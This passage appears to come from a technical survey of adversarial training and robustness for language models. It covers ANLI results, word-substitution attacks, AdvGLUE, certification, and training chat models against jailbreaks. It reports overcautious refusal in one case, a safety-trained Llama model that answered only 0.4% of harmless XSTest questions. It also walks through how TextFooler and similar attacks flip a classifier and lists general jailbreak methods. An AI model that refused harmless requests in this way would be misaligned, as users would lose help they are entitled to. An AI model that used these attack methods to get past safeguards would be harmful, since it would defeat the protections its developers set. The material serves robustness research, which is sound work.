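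The second error is bigger. ANLI's test sets include a subset by writers whose work is not in the training data, and RoBERTa scores 49.7% on it. Liu and colleagues list this as RoBERTa's score on the whole test set, and so report a gain of 7.3 points for ALUM. Jiang and colleagues list 53.7% for RoBERTa on the whole test set in their table, but their text still reports a gain of 7.4 points for SMART, which is its lead over the 49.7% subset score.

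Zhong and colleagues print ordinary RoBERTa's test scores in the development-set columns and leave its test columns empty. As a result, SMART appears to come closest to MAT on round 1 of the test set, at 2.3 points behind, but ordinary RoBERTa is only 0.9 points behind.

Their comparison also omits ALUM, which beats MAT on round 2 of the test set and trails it on the other two rounds. On the development sets, ALUM scores 57.7% and MAT 57.8%. When Liu and colleagues pretrained with ALUM and then fine-tuned with SMART, the development score rose by 1.1 points to about 58.8%, a point above MAT. This weakens the claim that MAT had the best ANLI results of its time, although the comparison is uneven because ALUM needs an extra week of pretraining.

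### How much of the difference is chance

An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points on a round of 1,000 examples, 1.4 on a round of 1,200, and 0.9 on the full test set of 3,200. When two models are tested on the same examples, the uncertainty of the difference between them depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If this happens on 30% of examples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points for a round of 1,000 and 1.0 for the full test set.

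MAT's lead of 1.2 points over SMART could then easily be due to chance, and on round 3 it is only two or three questions. Its lead of 3.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning is probably real. SMART and ALUM each lead the same baseline by about two standard errors, which is some evidence that their leads are real. None of these papers reports how much ANLI scores vary between random seeds, and all three took the baseline from Nie and colleagues, who may have tuned their model less.

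The gain from SMART is larger when there is less training data. Trained on the ANLI examples alone, RoBERTa scores 51.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 56.9% with SMART. Leaving out the 943,000 examples from SNLI and MNLI lowers accuracy by about three points with ordinary fine-tuning, but only slightly with SMART. This fits the view that SMART works by curbing overfitting.

For BERT-base, Zuo and colleagues report these development scores:

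| Development set | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 56.6 |
| Round 2 | 43.0 | 44.4 | 46.2 |
| Round 3 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 45.9 |
| All rounds | 46.8 | 47.8 | 49.3 |

SALT's 2.5-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning is about two and a half standard errors, and its 1.5-point gain over SMART is about one and a half. SMART's one-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues reported a stronger baseline on the same set, where BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning scored 48.2%, higher than SMART in this table. They fine-tuned on all four NLI collections, while Zuo and colleagues mention only ANLI's 163,000 examples, so the difference may come from the training data.

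### What a higher ANLI score means

Zhong and colleagues describe ANLI as a measure of performance against adversarial attacks. People wrote those attacks in 2019 against models that were not trained with SMART or MAT. They changed whole sentences, whereas the opponent in adversarial fine-tuning shifts embeddings by amounts far too small to replace a word. A gain on ANLI therefore shows that the training transfers to a different kind of difficulty. It does not show whether the model resists the opponent it trained against or an attacker who can query it.

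The content of the problems also makes a direct link unlikely. Nie and colleagues had 500 development examples from each round annotated by hand. On average, 58% required outside knowledge or reasoning from additional facts, and 27% involved numbers, often dates and ages. Making a model's output stable within a radius of 0.00001 does not teach it to calculate an age. Any benefit is presumably indirect, from preserving more of what the model learned in pretraining.

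Part of SMART's gain may come from how the researchers selected the test examples. Rounds 2 and 3 contain problems that fooled RoBERTa, so a model that makes different mistakes from RoBERTa's has an advantage there even if it isn't better overall. XLNet, trained in the ordinary way, is 6.2 points behind RoBERTa on round 1 but 1.8 ahead on round 2 and 3.9 ahead on round 3. SMART shows a similar pattern against ordinary RoBERTa, with a deficit of 1.4 points on round 1 and leads of 0.9 and 5.9 on rounds 2 and 3. For BERT-base, which was not the target in those rounds, SMART's gains are small on every round and smallest on round 3. This evidence is only circumstantial, but it is a reason to be cautious about the large gain on round 3.

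A model can also answer many of the problems without understanding how the two texts relate. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses. It scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds, so on rounds 2 and 3 the full model's lead was at most 2.6 points. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored no better than chance, which suggests that the useful cues are specific to ANLI's writers. An adversarial method could raise the score by exploiting those cues better. Results on the subset by writers absent from the training data could test this, but none of the papers on SMART, SALT, ALUM and MAT reports them for its own method.

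ANLI is still harder to solve with shortcuts than MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the problems and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. Fine-tuned RoBERTa models kept 72% of it on MNLI and only 24% on ANLI.

A direct test of resistance to human attackers would repeat the collection process against an adversarially fine-tuned model and an ordinary one, with the same writers, pay and number of tries. It would compare the share of hypotheses that fool each model and pass the check (the last column of the first table). On Wikipedia premises, that share fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2 and 6.9% in round 3, even though writers had more tries after the first round.

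### Scores of large language models

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models on ANLI. They gave the models an instruction without examples and asked for a one-word answer. Only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering. The scores are simple averages over the test sets of the three rounds.

| Model | ANLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 |
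| GPT-4o | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on ANLI | 56.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 |

MAT's three scores average 58.8% on this measure. Qwen3.8-27B scores 16 points higher without any fine-tuning for the experiment, a far larger gap than that between MAT and ordinary fine-tuning. Grok's score comes from only 400 items per task, and the models that answered directly would probably do better if they could reason first. DeepSeek's low score may partly reflect its strong tendency to predict one label.

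The pretraining data for these models may have included ANLI's texts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found passages from 72% of the round 1 premises and 71% of the round 2 premises in the public training data of an earlier OLMo version. They found only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses, so the pretraining data probably included the source articles but not the problems themselves.

A perfect score may not be attainable, or even desirable. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) quotes a finding by Madaan and colleagues that most "incorrect" NLI predictions are on questions where people may also disagree. In ANLI, one of the three people who checked the melee-weapon example chose "neutral".

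### VAULT: generated examples and an implausible baseline

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *VAULT*, automate much of ANLI's procedure, with language models in place of the writers and checkers. The model under attack is a RoBERTa-base model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each SNLI premise, the method does the following:

1. It retrieves one similar example for each of the three labels, scoring similarity by both meaning and shared words.
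2. Llama 4 Scout reads these examples and writes a new hypothesis for a given label.
3. If the RoBERTa model classifies the new pair correctly, the method discards it.
4. Three other language models label the pair, and it survives only if all three agree with the intended label.
5. The RoBERTa model trains on the surviving pairs mixed with original SNLI examples, and the process starts again.

Each retrieval method produced about 30,000 candidates, of which 6,000 to 6,600 were kept. With the best mixture, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 54.7% to 72.0% on MNLI and from 75.0% to 81.0% on ANLI.

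VAULT's ANLI figures cannot come from the usual test. RoBERTa-large, which has nearly three times as many parameters as VAULT's baseline and was trained on MNLI as well as SNLI, scores 31.1% on that test. A smaller model trained on SNLI alone should do no better, yet the baseline scores 75.0% before VAULT is applied, level with Qwen3.8-27B. The baseline also scores 20 points higher on ANLI than on MNLI, whereas other fine-tuned models score much lower on ANLI. The same table gives 57.9% on ANLI for T5-XXL, a far larger model trained on 685,000 synthetic examples.

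Kazoom and colleagues do not state which rounds or which split of ANLI they used, but they probably used a sample of their own. Of the 20 ANLI scores for the versions with a single retrieval method, 19 correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 2,002, and no combination of ANLI's official test or development rounds has that size. If the sample came from the training sets, that would explain the high baseline, because those sets include the hypotheses that failed to fool the model. In round 1, BERT-large classified about 70% of all the hypotheses as the writers intended, so a score of 75% for RoBERTa-base on such a mixture would not be surprising.

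The six-point improvement may still be real, since both scores presumably come from the same sample and the gain is several times the sampling error for 2,002 examples. Training on the 685,000 synthetic examples instead raised RoBERTa-base only to 77.1%, so a small set of examples aimed at the model's mistakes seems to help more than a large untargeted set. However, the 81.0% score is not comparable with MAT's 58.3%.

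## Attacks on the trained model and the AdvGLUE test set

An automatic attack queries the trained model and keeps editing a text until the model's answer changes, so it adapts to each model, unlike the fixed problems in ANLI. Training on perturbed embeddings usually forces such an attack to make more edits but seldom stops it. Training on edited text protects better, though mainly against edits like those used in training.

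### How word-substitution attacks work

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), needs only the probabilities that the model gives to the labels. It attacks a text as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. The words with the largest falls matter most.
2. For the most important word, list up to 50 near-synonyms, using word vectors designed to keep synonyms close together and antonyms apart.
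3. Discard candidates that are the wrong part of speech, and those that change the sentence too much according to a separate sentence-comparison network.
4. If a remaining candidate flips the answer, stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most, and go on to the next word.

Suppose a model gives "a funny, moving film" a 95% probability of being positive. Deleting "funny" lowers this to 70%, deleting "moving" to 80% and deleting "film" to 94%, so the attack starts with "funny". Replacing "funny" with "comical" lowers the probability to 62%, and then replacing "moving" with "stirring" lowers it to 45%. The attack has succeeded with two changes because the probability is now below 50%.

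BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) works in much the same way but takes its candidate words from BERT's own predictions of what fits each position, so they read more naturally in context. However, words with opposite meanings often fit the same context, so "good" may become "bad". Two other attacks are TextBugger, which also misspells words, and HotFlip, which needs access to the model's parameters because it uses gradients to estimate which swap will do the most damage.

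All of these attacks search only a small part of the possible edits. For a text of 20 words with 50 candidate substitutes each, TextFooler makes about a thousand queries, but there are more than $10^{34}$ possible combinations. A successful substitution may therefore exist even when an attack fails to find one.

### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Take 100 test inputs, of which the model classifies 90 correctly. If the attack turns 60 of those 90 into errors, 30 of the 100 inputs are still correct, so accuracy under attack is 30%. The attack success rate is 60 out of 90, or 67%. In general,

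$$\text{accuracy under attack}=\text{ordinary accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}).$$

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the two measures in the same way and collects results for detectors of hate speech, spam and misinformation. In one result, a word-level attack cut a misinformation detector's accuracy from 77.8% to 22.7%, a success rate of 71%.

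The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose a second model classifies only 60 of the 100 inputs correctly and the attack flips 35 of them. Its attack success rate is 58%, lower than the first model's 67%, but its accuracy under attack is only 25%. Reporting the success rate alone can therefore make a defence that damages ordinary accuracy look better than it is.

### Attacks that change the right answer

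These measures assume that the original label is still correct for the edited text. Chai and colleagues argue that real attackers have a reason to preserve the meaning, since a threat fails if the reader no longer recognizes it as one. An automatic attack preserves meaning only as far as its built-in similarity checks require. In one example that Chai and colleagues reprint, replacing "bitches" with "knuckleheads" changes a hate-speech detector's label to "non-hate". Because the edit removed the slur, a person might well agree with the new label.

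In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) had people judge the output of two synonym-substitution attacks. The substitutions often failed to preserve the meaning, and 38% of them introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers tightened the similarity limits until people agreed that the meaning was preserved, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

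A weak search makes a model look more robust than it is, while invalid examples make it look less robust, because reasonable changes of answer count as mistakes. Comparing two models under the same attack reduces the second error but doesn't remove it, since a model that responds correctly to a changed meaning would score worse than one that ignores the change.

### How AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ were built

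Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) designed *Adversarial GLUE*, or AdvGLUE, to deal with invalid examples. They applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks (SST-2, QQP, QNLI, MNLI and RTE), targeting BERT and RoBERTa models. The methods include word substitutions, misspellings, rewritten sentences and distracting additions, and the collection also contains human-written examples. They filtered the results automatically and then had people check the labels. They found that around 90% of the automatically generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the human annotators too.

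AdvGLUE's labels are therefore more reliable than those of raw attack output, but the test set is fixed. Like ANLI, it contains examples that fooled particular models, and these examples are not tailored to the weaknesses of a new model.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) later made the AdvGLUE++ set for *DecodingTrust*, a study of the trustworthiness of GPT models. They attacked newer chat models, including Alpaca and Vicuna, with word-level methods such as TextFooler, TextBugger and SememePSO, which uses a swarm algorithm to search combinations of substitutions.

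Models can score much lower on AdvGLUE than on GLUE. In *SALMAN*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with ROSE, an existing method that tries to improve robustness by restricting which parameters change. The model scored 94.8% on SST-2 and 37.7% on the AdvGLUE version. They then gave more weight to fragile training examples, meaning those where the network greatly stretches or shrinks the distances between neighbouring texts. The AdvGLUE score rose to 41.2%, while the SST-2 score stayed at 94.8%. On RTE, the AdvGLUE score rose from 35.5% to 40.8%, again with no change in ordinary accuracy.

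These gains amount to only about five more correct answers on SST-2 and four on RTE, since the AdvGLUE development set has 148 examples for SST-2 and 81 for RTE.

### The defence benchmark and FreeLB with a wider search

Papers on defences have often tested them under different limits on the attacker, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared a range of defences under the same limits on the share of words an attack may change, the number of candidates for each word, the required similarity to the original and the number of queries. It tested them on classifying news stories by topic and film reviews by sentiment, using attacks that included TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

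They also modified FreeLB to search a wider region around each text with more ascent steps. Of the methods they compared, this variant, FreeLB++, was the most accurate on both unaltered and attacked text.

The result makes sense given the distances between word vectors. Two random vectors with the scale of BERT's initial embeddings are about 0.78 apart, while FreeLB's usual limits on GLUE restrict the perturbation of the whole text to a length of 0.15 to 0.6. Synonyms are closer than random words, so some single substitutions may fall within these limits, but a change of several words often would not. FreeLB++ is thus the best evidence that embedding perturbations can defend against word substitutions, but this evidence does not extend to SMART and MAT, whose perturbations are far smaller.

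### CreAT: perturbing the representation

In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual search for perturbations attacks the wrong part of the network. They found that on some tasks these perturbations raised the loss sharply but barely changed the output of the encoder, the pretrained part of the network below the new top layer. Training then made the top layer more stable but changed the encoder little.

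Their method, CreAT, looks for perturbations that affect both parts:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\tau\,\cos\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the encoder's output, the cosine measures how similar the two outputs are, and $\tau$ sets the importance of changing them. Setting $\tau=0$ gives the standard search. The model then trains on an equal mix of the losses on clean and perturbed text, with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

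CreAT improved ordinary accuracy most on reading and reasoning tasks. Averaged over four of these tasks and one named-entity recognition task, it raised BERT-base from 56.3 to 58.3, while standard adversarial training lowered it to 55.5 and SMART left it at 56.2. On MNLI, CreAT performed about the same as standard adversarial training (85.3% against 85.2%). Random perturbations scored 84.1%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning at 84.3%, so the direction of the perturbation does matter at this larger radius.

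For AdvGLUE, Wu and colleagues pretrained the model with CreAT for another 100,000 steps and then fine-tuned it normally. They also ran the same number of pretraining steps without perturbations, a control that many papers in this area lack. The table gives the mean development accuracy of BERT-base over five runs, in percent.

| Training | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | MNLI, same genres | MNLI, other genres | RTE | Average |
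|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3 | 50.8 | 40.1 | 32.6 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 35.4 |
| FreeLB fine-tuning | 31.6 | 51.0 | 45.4 | 33.5 | 21.9 | 42.0 | 37.6 |
| Extra ordinary pretraining | 32.0 | 48.5 | 43.4 | 27.6 | 20.8 | 45.9 | 36.4 |
| CreAT pretraining | 35.3 | 51.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 22.0 | 45.2 | 39.1 |

CreAT gains 3.7 points over the ordinary model and 2.7 over the control. FreeLB, which needs no extra pretraining, gains 2.2. The test set is so small that the standard error of one average is about 1.8 points. Repeating the training five times does not reduce this error because every run is tested on the same examples, so the ranking is plausible but not firmly established.

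Every model in the table scores below random guessing, which would average 44.4%. The AdvGLUE examples were chosen because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa models, which puts a BERT model at a disadvantage. BERT scored zero on the first round of ANLI for a similar reason. The low scores therefore don't mean that the models do worse than chance on altered text in general.

On the hidden test set, CreAT pretraining raised DeBERTa-large's overall score from 59.1 to 61.1. SST-2 rose from 57.9% to 63.5%, but RTE fell from 78.9% to 72.0% and both MNLI scores fell slightly. RoBERTa-large with SMART scored 52.0 on the same leaderboard, seven points below the newer DeBERTa-large without adversarial training.

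Wu and colleagues also tested reading comprehension with distracting sentences added to the passage. In the harder version, BERT-base had an F1 score of 65.7 after ordinary training, 67.4 with FreeLB and 69.5 with CreAT pretraining. Adding a sentence is very different from slightly shifting the embeddings, so the benefit seems to transfer to another kind of change here, although these passages were also fixed in advance.

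### Parameter-efficient fine-tuning

LoRA, the best-known method of fine-tuning only a small set of weights, adds a product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) combines such methods with adversarial training. The researchers take one step along the sign of the gradient, changing each embedding coordinate by 0.0001, and train on the perturbed embeddings.

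DeBERTa-v3 was tested on a small subset of Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions in 77 categories. The table shows how many percentage points adversarial training added to each method's accuracy. The noise columns show the results when words are replaced, deleted or swapped at random.

| Method | Clean text | Replaced words | Deleted words | Swapped words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
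| LoRA | 23.6 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 17.1 | 19.6 |
| BitFit (trains only bias terms) | 16.0 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 12.8 |
| Adapter (adds small layers) | 13.3 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that restricting the trainable parameters makes the adversarial signal more focused. A simpler possible explanation is that the models learned the task better. Every method gained more on clean text than on noisy text, so the difference between clean and noisy accuracy grew, as one would expect in that case. A gain of 23.6 points on clean text also suggests that the LoRA baseline had not learned the task well, perhaps because it needed more training steps or a higher learning rate.

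A second experiment separates the two effects more clearly. DeBERTa-v3 was trained with LoRA on 1,000 clean examples to classify relations between pairs of words, then tested on inputs with single-character edits. Such an edit can split a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments and move its embeddings far from the originals.

| Training | Clean | Deleted character | Swapped characters | Doubled character |
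|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| Random embedding noise (NEFTune) | 89.1 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 69.4 |
| Adversarial embedding noise | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| Adversarial noise plus chosen character edits | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

Training on adversarial perturbations of the embeddings made almost no difference and did no better than training on random noise. When Cohen and colleagues also trained on real character edits, using the gradient to pick the most harmful one, accuracy on edited text rose by 4 to 6 points. Accuracy on clean text barely changed, so the gain was in robustness.

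Results for text generation were less consistent. With LoRA and 200 training examples, FreeLB lowered a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD from 58.9% to 57.0% for clean questions, and from 47.3% to 44.0% when words were replaced with homophones. For Llama 2 7B on questions about tweets, FreeLB raised the F1 score from 68.1 to 76.6 on clean text and from 51.6 to 60.6 on text with deleted characters. SMART scored below ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons across the two tasks. The best method in each comparison trained the model on the most harmful of several rewordings that GPT-5.2 had written in advance, which also gave the model more varied text to learn from.

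All the edits in these tests were random or followed fixed rules. An attack that chose edits using the model's answers would almost certainly lower every score.

### Compressed models

Compression also changes a model after pretraining, and some of its effects on robustness do not involve an adversary. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, replaced the weight matrices of Llama 2 13B with products of smaller matrices that keep only the largest singular values. They then measured how many percentage points lower accuracy was on AdvGLUE++ than on GLUE. In the table, "70%" and "50%" give the share of the total singular values that each model keeps, and FWSVD and BASEL are methods that account for the importance of different weights or directions.

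| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| Plain SVD, 70% | 17.3 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Plain SVD, 50% | 19.6 | 9.9 | −3.2 |
| FWSVD, 70% | 15.4 | 5.6 | 25.5 |
| FWSVD, 50% | 30.2 | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| BASEL, 70% | 3.5 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| BASEL, 50% | 13.5 | 11.2 | 6.4 |

Asante and colleagues conclude that compression generally improves adversarial robustness. All six compressed models lose less accuracy than the original on QQP, but three of them lose much more on MNLI.

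The drop in accuracy is also a poor measure of robustness. Altering the input doesn't lower the accuracy of a model that guesses at random, so damage to a model's ordinary ability can look like robustness. Plain SVD had a negative drop on MNLI, meaning it was more accurate on the altered text than on the original, and this is hard to explain as resistance to attack. Accuracy on the altered text would be a safer basis for comparison.

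Asante and colleagues explain mathematically that discarding small singular values lowers a matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest remaining one. Earlier work had linked low condition numbers to robustness. But a matrix's largest singular value determines how much it can magnify a perturbation, and plain SVD leaves that value unchanged. A lower condition number therefore does not imply that the compressed layers respond less to the worst perturbation.

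Fine-tuning the models on mathematics or programming, without an adversary, also had mixed effects. For Llama 2 7B, the drop on SST-2 grew from 0.1 points to more than 34 with either kind of training, while the drop on QQP shrank from 9.9 points to 1.0 with mathematics and 4.5 with programming.

### Text-scoring models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test of embedding-based training against adaptive attacks. It covers retrievers and rerankers, which score a passage's relevance to a search query, and reward models, which score a chat model's answers. An attack on a reward model succeeds if it edits a rejected answer so that it scores higher than the preferred one.

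This definition avoids some of the problems with labels, because a bad answer full of random edits is still a bad answer. But a long series of fluent word swaps could, in principle, turn a bad answer into a good one.

The attacks searched far more extensively than TextFooler does. At each step they scored 256 edited versions and kept the best 16, for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 versions per text. Tamber and colleagues chose this budget because smaller ones made the models look more robust than they were. The table shows attack success rates for a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B, with the average number of steps in brackets; a failed attack counts as 512 steps. "Simple edits" are misspellings and duplicated, deleted or swapped words. "Fluent swaps" come from a masked language model, as in BERT-Attack.

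| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Fluent swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Embedding perturbations | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
| Combination of methods | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

Training on embedding perturbations lowered attack success rates by less than five percentage points, though attacks needed 31% to 51% more steps on average. Training on real edits was much more effective against edits of the same kind, but even when the methods were combined, fluent swaps still succeeded in 97% of cases.

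Training retrievers with embedding perturbations raised their average search-quality score from 57.0 to 58.1, the best result of any training method, including the combination, but it barely protected them from attack. Attacks with simple edits still succeeded 98.6% of the time, down from 99.7%, and HotFlip and fluent swaps succeeded every time.

Larger perturbations helped more. Training strength correlated positively with the number of edits an attacker needed for all three kinds of model and all three attacks, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.75 across three strengths and an untrained baseline. This agrees with the benchmark result for FreeLB++. Tamber and colleagues found that training with embedding perturbations helped less against attacks that insert whole sentences. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised an ordinary reranker's score 21.1% of the time, and this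 training lowered the rate only to 20.1%. Training on inserted text lowered it to 0.2% but made the reranker slightly easier to attack with word edits.

### Testing a randomised classifier

A classifier that samples new parameters or noise for each query can defeat a naive attack without being robust. TextFooler compares the model's probabilities before and after deleting a word, so random changes between queries may make it rank the words wrongly and choose poor substitutions. A fair test has to assume that the attacker knows the distribution but not the particular sample, and looks for a single altered input that lowers expected accuracy over that distribution.

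Pinot and colleagues followed this principle in their image experiments. They trained one network adversarially, generated attacks on it, and trained a second network normally on the attacked images. The mixture used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The attack used these probabilities and took 100 gradient steps to maximise the expected loss. On CIFAR-10, the mixture's accuracy under attack was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for standard adversarial training. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.83.

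Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) that maximising a randomized ensemble's expected loss can miss successful attacks. The gradient of the expected loss is a weighted average of the individual classifiers' gradients, so the search in effect attacks an average classifier that may not resemble any of them.

An example with two linear classifiers shows the problem. Suppose the correct label is positive, so each classifier is correct when its score is positive. The attacker can shift the input by $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$, a distance of at most 1, which changes the two scores to $0.9+\delta_1$ and $0.9+\delta_2$. The defender picks one of the two classifiers with equal probability.

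| Shift | First score | Second score | Average loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 100% |
| Against the first classifier, (−1, 0) | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 50% |
| Against the average, (−0.71, −0.71) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 100% |

The shift with the highest average loss fools neither classifier, so measured robustness would be perfect when the true figure is 50%. More gradient steps cannot help, because the search has already found the exact maximum. The objective itself is wrong, and Robey and colleagues object to cross-entropy as an attacker's objective for the same reason.

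Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, works through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change to the perturbation only if it lowers the mixture's expected accuracy. They prove that, for linear classifiers, if every member is correct and some permitted perturbation would fool at least one of them, ARC finds such a perturbation. They then attacked mixtures trained with Pinot and colleagues' method, using five network designs on CIFAR-10. The mixtures seemed about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network under the earlier attack, but were less robust than it under ARC.

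The accuracies that Pinot and colleagues reported suggest that their attack on the mixture was too weak. An attacker could ignore the second network and run the standard attack on the first. If the first network is as robust as their standard baseline, it would be right 42% of the time, and the mixture's accuracy could be at most $0.8\times0.42+0.2\times1=0.536$. They reported a slightly higher accuracy, 0.55, so the attack that took account of both networks was apparently weaker than an attack on the first network alone. With their other attack at its largest radius, the same calculation gives at most 0.48, and they reported 0.53.

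ARC's results remove the main experimental support for this way of building a mixture. They do not contradict the theorems on mixed strategies, which compare the players' best possible moves. They also don't affect MAT, which returns a single deterministic model that one can attack in the usual way.

### What certified bounds add

An attack can only demonstrate failures. If a model withstands an attack on 30% of the test inputs, its true robustness against all permitted changes is at most 30%, because a better search might find errors among those inputs too. The 0.55 for Pinot and colleagues' mixture was an upper bound of this kind, and ARC replaced it with a lower one. (For text, this reasoning holds only if the attack stays within the permitted changes and these preserve the label.)

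Certification, by contrast, gives a lower bound on robustness. An input is certified if a method proves that no permitted change can alter the model's answer, and the bound is the share of inputs that are both certified and answered correctly. If 20% of the inputs in the example meet both conditions, the true robustness is between 20% and 30%.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the network, layer by layer, under any allowed combination of synonyms. For example, a simple model might classify "a funny, moving film" by adding up a score for each word. If synonyms can lower the score of "funny" from 0.9 to 0.3, that of "moving" from 1.2 to 0.4 and that of "film" from 0 to −0.1, the lowest possible total is $0.3+0.4-0.1=0.6$. This is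 still positive, so no combination of these synonyms can flip the answer, and there is no need to test each combination.

In a deep network, the intervals widen with each layer because the method allows every unit to take its worst value at once, even when no single text could cause this. The bound may then fail to certify a safe input.

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for much larger networks. It adds random noise to an input many times and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that, with two labels and normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

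$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the most common answer under noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $p=0.99$, the radius is $2.33\sigma$. In practice one estimates a lower limit for $p$ from a finite number of draws, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

This version does not suit word embeddings well. The noise level $\sigma$ would have to be about 0.34 per coordinate to cover the typical distance of 0.78 between two words at BERT's initial scale. That is about 17 times the typical size of a coordinate, and so much noise would make the text almost unusable as input to the model. Covering the distance between synonyms takes less noise, but certified methods for text usually randomise the words instead, for example by masking some at random.

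Certificates also cover only the changes they are defined for, so a proof about a list of synonyms does not protect against misspellings, inserted sentences or synonyms missing from the list. Cohen, Simai and Shaham add that certification methods do not scale naturally to large generative models. FreeLB, SMART, SALT and MAT have no certificates for word substitutions, and Pinot and colleagues state that their mixture has no certified accuracy.

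## Training chat models against an attacker

An attacker who targets a chat model wants a harmful answer rather than a wrong label. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attack that gets past this training. Some jailbreaks append to the request a string of characters found by a gradient-guided search. Others use a second language model to reword the request until the target answers it, and others spread the request over several turns. A judge, usually another language model, decides which answers are harmful, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer.

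Unlike a classifier, which must output a label, a chat model can decline to answer. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that if a zero-sum game scores only harmful requests, refusing everything is an equilibrium strategy for the defender. Training could therefore reach an exact equilibrium of that game and still produce a model that refuses harmless requests.

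For this reason, an attack success rate means little without measures of needless refusal and general usefulness. To measure needless refusal, researchers can count how many questions the model answers from XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten questions that look dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a Linux process. WildJailbreak has a similar set of harmless prompts worded to resemble jailbreaks. To measure general usefulness, researchers can use a benchmark such as AlpacaEval, which reports how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model (the "win rate").

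The difference can be extreme. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose training had perturbed its internal states. It gave almost no harmful answers, but it answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 92.4%. (This is a different group from the one behind ALUM.)

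### Continuous adversarial training

Searching for jailbreak text at every training step is slow. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request instead, much as FreeLB and SMART do for classifiers. Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $y$ and a safe answer $\tilde y$. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective as

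$$\min_\theta\;-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)}\;-\;\mathbb{E}\,\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u).$$

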